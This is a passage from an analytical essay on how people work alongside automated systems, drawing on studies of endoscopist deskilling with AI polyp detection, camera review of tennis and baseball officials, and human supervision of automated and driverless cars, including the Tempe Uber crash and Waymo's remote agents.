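The task may have suited the endoscopists partly because it fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition well. Polyps have regular visual patterns, and endoscopists get feedback when the laboratory reports on the ones they remove. After learning from hundreds of these reports, an endoscopist may have a good sense of which polyps they tend to misjudge. The endoscopists also had to answer only a narrow question about a polyp already in view. They watched recordings and didn't have to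 steer a colonoscope while thinking about the advice, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they would do both in a live procedure.

### Detection without AI before and after its arrival

Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they stop practising applies to endoscopists if AI does part of the looking. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss at four Polish centres that introduced the AI system ENDO-AID in late 2021. As part of a trial, the AI was then on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, when endoscopists were still getting used to the system.

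The 19 endoscopists were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of nearly 28 years in medicine.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who regularly had AI became less motivated and less focused when it was off. They also point out that this could exaggerate the benefit of AI in other trials. If using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, comparing their work with and without AI will overstate how much it helps.

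Another plausible explanation for the fall in detection is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the study's colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, for reasons other than age and sex, detection would have fallen even if the endoscopists had worked as before. Sánchez adds that the two periods fell in different seasons.

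Detection was only about 13 per cent higher with AI than without it, compared with 26 per cent in the pooled trials of the same software. If endoscopists had got worse only when the AI was off, the gap should have been unusually wide. Detection rates with and without AI were both below the original 28.4 per cent. This could be because the patients had changed, or because endoscopists had begun to steer less carefully all the time, which would have given the AI less to detect as well. The numbers are too small to tell which, and the researchers had no data on how long each withdrawal took, which might have helped.

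Chance may also have contributed. The centre that started with the highest detection rate, 39.7 per cent, had the largest fall, as would be expected if its earlier rate was partly luck. Much of the overall fall also came from a few endoscopists. The rate for the five women fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

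Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. A lapse in attention seems more likely. Either is equally bad for the patient, but an endoscopist could correct a lapse much faster than relearn a skill.

### Studies since

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

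| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their starting odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12), so a moderate decline is possible.

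This does not directly contradict the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the AI had been removed, while Budzyń and colleagues measured it on days without AI, when endoscopists still had it on other days. People might pay less attention while they expect the AI to return, and recover once it has gone. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, where AI makes the most difference. Since the AI did not help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, they may never have depended on it.

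A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), tested 53 endoscopists who still had access to AI. They did 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving at colonoscopies without AI, and those who started with low rates neither improved nor declined. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But people may improve over three years for many reasons, and these endoscopists might have improved more if they had never had AI.

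Training with AI might even build skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could account for the result.

Of the three colonoscopy studies, one found a decline in physicians' abilities, though it has a serious rival explanation, and two found no decline. Scientific American's *Early results are in—and they’re not good* still reported in July 2026 that studies show reliance on AI degrades physicians' abilities. It cited a survey in which 77 per cent of American physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

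### What would prove deskilling

To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to randomly assign endoscopists, not just patients, to work with or without AI for a year or more. They would measure every endoscopist's detection rate without AI at the beginning and end. Suppose the rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent in the group that used AI and from 28 to 24 per cent in the group that didn't. AI would then explain only 2 points of the 6-point fall, and something else would explain the other 4. The Polish study had no comparison group working without AI, so this calculation isn't possible with its data.

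A trial would also need a measure that doesn't depend on how many adenomas the patients have. A second endoscopist could examine each patient straight afterwards and count the adenomas the first one missed. This is expensive and unpleasant for patients, but a change in who is on the waiting list would be much less likely to distort the measure.

The researchers could then take the AI away for good and keep measuring detection, to tell whether the endoscopists had lost skill or had only become less attentive. If detection recovered within days, they had probably just been paying less attention. If it stayed low for months, or recovered only with retraining, they had lost some of their skill. Records of their eye movements and of how long they took to withdraw the colonoscope would show whether they were looking less thoroughly or failing to recognise polyps that they looked at directly.

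Such a trial would need roughly 800 colonoscopies in each of its two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and about 3,400 per group to detect a fall half that size. The true numbers would be higher, because colonoscopies by the same endoscopist tend to have similar results. A trial with thousands of patients but only a dozen endoscopists would still provide little evidence about endoscopists in general.

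## Tennis and baseball officials corrected by cameras

In professional tennis and baseball, cameras record where the ball went whether or not anyone disputed the official's call, so researchers can count even the mistakes that nobody noticed, whereas the colonoscopy researchers could not count the polyps that nobody saw. Contextual information is also of little use in a line call, because what an official knows about the players doesn't affect whether the ball was in or out.

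### How the cameras work

Both sports use a system called Hawk-Eye. In tennis, six to ten cameras around the court film the ball, and a computer combines their views to calculate the ball's three-dimensional path and where it landed. Hawk-Eye's maker puts the average error at 3.6 mm, for a ball 67 mm wide, according to *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026). *Fault or future*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, cites a reported margin of 2.2 mm for the current system.

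Hawk-Eye could misjudge a ball that lands a millimetre or two outside the line, but officials misjudge balls that land much farther out. Before players were allowed to ask for reviews, officials ruled that about a quarter of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line were in.

The system can also fail outright. The Next Web (2025) reports that the Gaelic Athletic Association suspended it in 2022 after it wrongly disallowed a clear point in a football semi-final. Clay-court tennis tournaments did not use it in its early years, partly because it might have contradicted the ball mark the umpire was pointing to.

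### Tennis officials under review

From 2006, tennis players could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye settle it on a big screen. They had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when the official was right. Hawk-Eye had recorded some tournaments before then, so Almog and colleagues could compare 109 men's matches without review to 589 with it. They worked out the officials' original calls from the records of challenges and from how each point continued. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the officials must have called it in.

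The table shows how the rate of mistakes changed once review was possible, after adjustment for ball speed, score and match type.

| Where the ball landed | Mistaken call | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 mm outside the line | "In" | +8.6 | −0.1 to 16.3 |
| Up to 20 mm inside | "Out" | −4.1 | −11.4 to 4.0 |
| 20 to 40 mm inside | "Out" | −7.7 | −13.6 to −1.3 |

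The first two changes could each be due to chance. All three together are stronger evidence of a shift towards "in". The change just outside the line exceeded the average change in the two bands inside it by 14.5 points (interval 1.7 to 25.9). But nearly all the matches without review were earlier, and they came from a different mix of tournaments. Among tournaments that appear in both periods, the difference was 10.2 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15).

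Almog and colleagues suggest that officials shifted because one kind of mistake is more awkward to correct. If an official wrongly calls a ball "in" during a rally, the reversal settles the point, because the ball was out. A wrong "out" call stops play. When it is reversed, the chair umpire, who is in charge of the match, has to judge whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that decision too.

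An official who wants to avoid trouble should therefore call "out" only when fairly sure. As with the bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment, the threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. If the two mistakes are equally unpleasant, the official should call "out" whenever the chance that the ball was out is above 50 per cent. If a wrong "out" is twice as unpleasant as a wrong "in", the threshold rises to 67 per cent, and the official will call more close balls "in" despite seeing them just as well as before.

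Officials also seem to have reacted to individual reversals. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, they called more of the later close balls in that match "in", and after it overturned an "in" call, they called fewer of them "in". The reaction to a wrong "out" was about 9 percentage points larger per reversal (*p* = 0.03). Since players choose what to challenge, this evidence is only suggestive.

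### Whether officials took less care

Almog and colleagues found no sign that officials' first calls generally got worse with camera review, even though people might try less when a machine corrects their mistakes, as in the model of effort by Athey and colleagues. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the rate of wrong first calls was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8, so it may not have changed. But on serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, or nearly a quarter.

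These conclusions are more cautious than those in the study's first version. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), the first version found that umpires became more accurate overall, except in some situations such as close serves. In the November 2026 version, the overall improvement is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for differences between matches, and the main finding is the shift from one kind of mistake to the other.

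In the same data, officials without review got 13.9 out of every 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of the line wrong. With review, they got 12.5 wrong at first, challenges corrected about 3.5 of those, and 9 stayed wrong. Hawk-Eye alone would have left almost none wrong, by definition, since its calls are the standard here. Review therefore made officials more accurate than they were alone, but not more accurate than Hawk-Eye, which is augmentation without complementarity. The combination fell short because players challenged on only about 2.6 per cent of points. They very rarely ran out of challenges, so they could have challenged most of the calls that stayed wrong.

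### Wimbledon without line judges

Tournaments could get rid of those remaining mistakes by letting the cameras make every call. By 2025, all events on the men's tour and many on the women's tour did so, according to eNCA's *Wimbledon line-calling tech malfunctions* (2025). Wimbledon, which had used line judges for nearly 150 years, replaced them that year. It kept the chair umpire and retained 80 former line judges as assistants on court, but *You still cannot be serious!*, from City St George's, notes that the assistants could not make calls.

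On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, with Pavlyuchenkova one point from winning the game, Kartal hit a backhand that landed well beyond the baseline, but no "out" call came. Pavlyuchenkova saw that the ball was long and stopped, and the chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, halted play. After a phone call, he announced that the system had been unable to track the ball, so the players would replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game but won the match.

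Wimbledon first said that an operator had switched the system off for that one point. It later found that the tracking had been off on part of the court for a whole game and had missed three calls, as BBC's *'Human error'* and Sky Sports reported. Helwerth had made the first two of those calls himself, unaware that the system was down, according to the club's statement quoted in EssentiallySports' *Wimbledon issues apology to Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova after controversial call stirs debate*.

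The failure was hard to detect because an automated system announces only the balls that are out, so it is normally silent when a ball is in and also silent when it is switched off. In PBS's *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*, the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, said that two other officials should have told Helwerth that the tracking was down. Instead, a player and an umpire who had watched the ball noticed the problem.

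Unlike umpires in earlier years, Helwerth had no line judge to ask and no replay review, which Wimbledon had scrapped (Associated Press, 2025). Television replays showed that the ball was out, but he had no procedure for using them. It is debatable whether he should have made the call himself. Pavlyuchenkova thought he should have, and Satish, in *Wimbledon apologises to Pavlyuchenkova and Kartal for line-call error*, quotes her as saying, "That's why he's there." Helwerth had, after all, judged the two earlier balls. The club replied that he had followed the established process.

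Bolton rejected the idea of bringing back line judges because the problem was that the system had been off. The club changed the system so that nobody could repeat this error. That is a reasonable fix for a known fault, but it doesn't give the umpire any more information when the tracking fails in some other way.

### Baseball's limited right to ask

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed an imaginary zone above home plate and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players appeal these calls to an automated system that uses Hawk-Eye tracking. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The umpire calls every pitch. The batter, the pitcher or the catcher (who receives the ball behind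 the plate) may challenge a call immediately by tapping their head, and the system's ruling is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if it fails.

Whether a ball or strike call is correct depends partly on how the strike zone is defined. The system checks whether the ball touches a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. The rectangle is 17 inches wide and runs from 27 to 53.5 per cent of the batter's height. The traditional rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone, so a pitch could clip the front of that zone and miss the rectangle.

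Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and won 54 per cent of them, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The success rates below also include the league's earlier spring training trial, from Sports Illustrated's *Baseball new ABS challenge system numbers suggest one position crucial*, and the count to mid-June, from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

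| | Catchers | Batters | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring training trial | 56% | 50% | 41% |
| 2026, to mid-June (4,452 challenges) | 59.4% | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| 2026, full regular season | 59% | 49% | 40% |

Catchers have the best view because they are directly behind the plate and the ball comes to them, while the pitcher is about 60 feet away. Incentives may matter too. *There's loads of ABS data from last season* (2026), on the league's own website, suggests that catchers can consider the whole game, whereas batters can challenge only during their brief turns at the plate.

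But a success rate also depends on which calls a player chooses to challenge. A player who challenges only when almost certain will win more often than an equally sharp-eyed team-mate who takes more chances. Batters can challenge only strikes, and catchers and pitchers only balls, so if umpires get one kind of call wrong more often, the success rates will differ even if everyone sees equally well. Catchers and pitchers challenge the same calls for the same team, so the gap between their success rates is better evidence that position matters. But a pitcher may be left with the doubtful calls that the catcher has already let pass.

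In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) studied both the calls that players challenged and those they let stand. After adjusting for the state of the game, they found that batters' decisions followed the true location of the pitch less closely than those of catchers and pitchers. The typical error was 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for catchers and pitchers. This error reflects both misjudging where the ball went and being inconsistent about when to challenge, and the data don't show how much each contributes.

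### When a challenge is worth using

A doctor can reject an AI's advice as often as they like, but a baseball player who challenges a call and is wrong uses up a challenge the team may need later. A player who disagrees with the umpire therefore also has to consider how likely the challenge is to succeed and how much is at stake.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues express this as a rule. Let *q* be the chance that the challenge succeeds, *G* the number of runs the team can expect to gain if it does, and *L* the number it can expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. The player should challenge when

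*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or *q* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

They give two first-inning examples. Starling Marte took a called third strike with two runners on base and did not challenge, although the tracking put the pitch about 2.4 inches outside the zone. Correcting the call would have been worth 0.782 runs. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged a first pitch with nobody on base, which was worth 0.032 runs. If losing a challenge meant giving up 0.1 runs (an invented figure), Marte should have challenged with any chance of success above 11 per cent, and Lowe only with a chance above 76 per cent.

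Marte could not have been sure that the pitch was outside. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues estimate that a batter to whom it looked 2.4 inches outside, with nothing else to go on, should give a challenge only a 39 per cent chance of success, because batters' impressions are often off by more than 2.4 inches and most called strikes really are strikes. A challenge was still worth making because so much was at stake, and according to the tracking it would have succeeded.

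Success rates are therefore a poor measure of how well players use their challenges. When Pipping-Gamón and colleagues applied their rule to 983 later games, it made more challenges than the players had and won a smaller share of them, but recovered 18.5 per cent more runs. The gain is only 0.084 runs per game for both teams together, or about one run every 12 games. The estimate also assumes that players would follow the rule perfectly and that all their past errors came from misjudging the pitch.

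J. T. Realmuto had the highest success rate among catchers who challenged often, at 81 per cent. William Contreras won 57 per cent of his challenges, slightly below the average for catchers, but he made the most challenges (185) and prevented the most runs.

By mid-June, players had won 55.1 per cent of challenges with the bases empty but only 41.3 per cent with the bases loaded. Pressure may worsen players' judgement, or the drop may reflect good strategy, since players should accept a lower chance of success when more is at stake. *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason* (Blum, 2026) reported that batters' success rate rose to 57 per cent in the first two rounds of the playoffs, but with only 51 challenges, the rise could easily be chance.

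Baseball umpires seem to have adapted, as tennis officials did. Lee and colleagues analysed 4.1 million pitches from 2015 to 2026 and found that the strike zone umpires called in 2026 moved further towards the automated zone than the earlier trend would predict. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their next calls near that edge of the zone, but this adjustment did not consistently last into the next game. The league introduced the new definition of the zone and the challenges together, so either could explain the overall change.

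### Reviewing, replacing or waiting to be asked

| What the machine does | Example | Mistakes that remain | If the cameras fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews every call and corrects it unasked | None in the leagues described here | Few, but play may already have stopped | The official's call stands |
| Makes every call | Wimbledon from 2025; Korean baseball from 2024 | Few | Nobody makes the call unless the umpire steps in |
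| Rules only when a player asks | Tennis from 2006; American baseball from 2026 | Those that nobody challenges | The official's call stands |

Letting the machine make every call is clearly more accurate than waiting for players to challenge. But research on the system's development, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that technical limits, cost, continuity with the zone umpires already called and the wish to preserve gamesmanship all shaped Major League Baseball's choice of challenges. Challenges also keep umpires in practice, because they still call every pitch. Umpires can therefore carry on if the cameras fail, whereas Helwerth had to take over without knowing that he was needed.

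Reviewing every call would catch the mistakes that players miss and keep the official in practice, but some corrections come too late. In tennis, a wrong "out" call ends a rally that can't be resumed. The cameras show where the ball landed, but not whether the player would have reached it, so the chair umpire has to judge that from having watched the player move. This is the part of the job closest to embodied judgement, and the shift towards "in" calls suggests that officials prefer to avoid it.

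## Drivers and remote staff who supervise automated cars

Someone who supervises an automated car may have only a second or two to notice a failure and cannot undo a crash, whereas the umpire at Wimbledon could stop play and order a replay when the ball tracking failed. Companies have put these supervisors either in the driver's seat, watching the road, or at a remote desk, waiting for the car to send a question.

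### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was there to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cabin video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

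| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | Car continues |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Car continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Car continues |
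| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Software holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software kept changing its classification of her and each time discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

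Uber had added the one-second delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Even after the delay, the car did not brake hard, because the design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent a collision, not if it would only make one less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on and its sensors working ideally, using 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

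Uber meant to divide the work in the usual way, with the machine sensing more than a person could and a person making the critical decision. But although the car had more than five seconds of sensor data, it didn't warn the operator until a fifth of a second before the crash. She had to spot the danger herself as well as decide what to do about it.

### An operator with little to do

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

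The NTSB called this distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system poorly, usually because it rarely fails. Automation bias is similar in that the person also stops looking for evidence. Uber rarely reviewed its cabin videos, yet in the 11 months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. This suggests that watching television at work was more than one operator's misconduct, although she had set out the phone before the drive. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos, and she had already completed the route 73 times in automated mode.

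About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The second operator mainly took notes, but could also have spotted a hazard or reminded the first to watch the road. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision and risk assessment among the contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

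### Why attention fades

Drivers who supervise automated cars can miss hazards even without a phone to distract them. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Participants detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also found the monitoring demanding and stressful, so they seem to have kept trying.

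The researcher Hancock has argued that laboratory experiments produce such declines in vigilance by imposing an artificial monitoring task on people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, disputes this, citing similar failures in realistic driving studies and in military surveillance. Real driving may well be less tedious than driving in a simulator, but hazards are also much rarer on real roads.

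Because failures are rare, the driver has little chance to learn that looking away is dangerous. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 hours, and its driver looks away a third of the time (both figures are invented). The driver will be looking away during a mistake about once in 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Until then, every glance at the phone seems harmless. Kahneman and Klein argue that trustworthy intuition requires prompt feedback, which this driver doesn't get. If engineers make the car ten times as reliable, the wait becomes 15 years. The car is then much safer overall, but the driver has even less reason to keep watching.

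### How long it takes to take over

A driver who has stopped paying attention first has to return to the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on the subject, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

A driver can act without understanding the traffic, however. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each one, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated their speeds.

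| What researchers measured | Time in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate action, average across published studies | 2.72 (study averages from 0.69 to 19.79) | Liang and colleagues |
| First deliberate action, average of 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers | 1.14 | Liang and colleagues |
| Time after which people got no better at placing the other cars | 7 to 12 | Lu and colleagues |
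| Time needed to judge the other cars' relative speeds | 20 or more | Lu and colleagues |

At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 220 metres in seven seconds. A driver may be steering for well over 100 metres before knowing where all the other cars are. However, Lu and colleagues' participants had to reconstruct the whole scene, and a driver who sees brake lights ahead can brake without knowing where every car is.

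An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and a tenth takes 12, the average is 3 seconds, but a car that gives 3 seconds' warning won't give the tenth driver enough time. But Liang and colleagues found that takeovers get worse when the warning is unnecessarily long, and one study they cite suggests that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

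Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found that drivers took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that needed their eyes, and faster when the request came as a sound or vibration. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a more recent review of 51 studies, associates alerts with a 65 per cent reduction in takeover time.

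An alert can help an operator take over quickly, as it did for the Tempe operator earlier in her trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that it was switching to manual control, and she took over three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alarm came only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Other cars have also warned too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations their steering systems couldn't handle. The cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lanes.

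### Cars that steer while the driver watches

Many ordinary cars now have partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot or General Motors' Super Cruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver has to keep watching the road. If the car's steady control and the driver's judgement complemented each other, these cars should crash less.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash-avoidance system. But something else about the cars or their owners, such as better headlights, probably explains much of the difference, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for partial automation.

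MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reports more favourable results from police and manufacturers' records. Cars with lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, had significantly fewer of the injury crashes that the feature might prevent, as did cars with automatic emergency braking. But the records don't show whether the driver was using lane centring at the time, so they can't be used to tell whether supervised steering prevents crashes. The case for emergency braking is simpler because it works without supervision.

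Drivers may also supervise less as they get used to the system. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial with a Volvo that could steer itself. In the second part of the trial, drivers were more likely to disengage, with their eyes or hands, when the car was steering than when they drove it themselves. The NTSB named inattention and over-reliance among the probable causes of two crashes involving partial automation, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018.

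Carmakers can monitor drivers' attention, but many have done it poorly. The researcher Alexandra Mueller said in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* that many cars did not adequately check whether drivers were watching the road or ready to take control. Only one system, from Lexus, was rated acceptable. IIHS's president told Claims Journal that there were no federal regulations on this.

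How the controls work may also affect how willing drivers are to step in. Mueller surveyed 1,260 owners for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped steering. The answers suggested that drivers were more engaged when the system stayed on. Mueller thinks drivers are reluctant to intervene if they have to keep switching the system back on. Owners of different makes may also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

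Many drivers step in without waiting for a warning. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers and closely examined 6,206 of them. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off in 65.6 per cent of cases, partly because braking or steering can itself switch the system off. Takeovers were more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human driving predicted, which suggests that drivers noticed when the car was braking too little.

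Drivers were often in more danger just after they took over. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of cases, the car came closer to colliding in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch, since braking takes time to work. The data show how attentive drivers take over, but they include only takeovers, so they can't show how often a driver should have stepped in and didn't.

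### Driverless taxis and the closed freeway

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has removed the driver. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. In that analysis, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on how well the human comparison matches the roads Waymo's cars use. IIHS, an outside body, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, reporting that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68 per cent lower than those of human drivers.

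These results are much stronger than any for partial automation. They show that a car can be safer than ordinary drivers without anyone inside watching the road. They don't show what the software would achieve by itself, because Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff.

Automated cars can perform very well on average and still have a dangerous weakness. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) reports that another had tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. The department said that the cars' repeated entry into construction zones was an imminent hazard to public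 safety. It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the company's corrective steps had not prevented more of them.

Waymo told Fortune that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything. It paused freeway rides in all its markets but kept running on city streets. The state will lift its restriction only when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

Better sensors alone might not have prevented these incidents. A car can detect every cone and still misread which lanes are closed, or detect a patrol car without recognising that the officer is holding traffic back. Human drivers usually understand both situations at a glance. This advantage in judgement may not depend on being physically present, since someone watching a good video could probably tell as well.

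### What remote staff do

When Waymo's software can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to a remote agent, who sees what the car transmits, such as camera images. The agent might confirm that a lane is closed. Waymo said in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, quoted in The Verge's *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, that agents give advice "only when requested" by the driving system.

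Waymo's fleet response agents do not steer, brake or accelerate, and the software makes the final decision, Waymo's safety chief told senators in testimony reported by CleanTechnica's *Waymo's fully autonomous vehicles have fleet response agents in the Philippines* (2026). This reverses the usual arrangement in hospitals, where the AI advises and a doctor decides. A separate Waymo team in the United States handles crashes and other incidents, and only that team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

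Wrong advice is still a problem when a remote agent advises and the software decides. TechYes (2026) links remote agents to an incident in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus with its stop arm extended. The software's final say protects passengers from an agent's mistake only if the software has grounds to reject the advice, and it may have few, because it requests help when its confidence is low.

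Waymo's figures put an upper limit on how much help its cars get from remote staff. In *Advice, not control* (2026), the company said that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, and at most about 1 minute 45 seconds of an agent's time per ride. If each question took half a minute to answer (an invented figure), agents working without a break could answer three or four per ride. The true number is presumably lower, but these totals don't show how often the cars ask for help or how often the agents are wrong.

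Senator Markey sent questions to seven companies and published the findings in March 2026. Markey's office (2026) described a "patchwork of safety practices" and a serious lack of transparency about remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports Markey's concern that some of these staff work overseas. Distance could delay a response or leave an agent less familiar with local roads, but even an agent in the next city would see only what the car transmits.

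### The driver's seat and the remote desk

| | Person in the driver's seat | Waymo's remote agent |
|---|---|---|
| Usual task | Watch the road | Answer the car's questions |
| Who has to notice trouble | The person | The software |
| Time to respond | Often a few seconds | As long as the car can safely wait |
| What the person can perceive | The road itself and the car's movement | What the car transmits |
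| Physical risk in a crash | Yes | No |
| Final decision | The person | The software |

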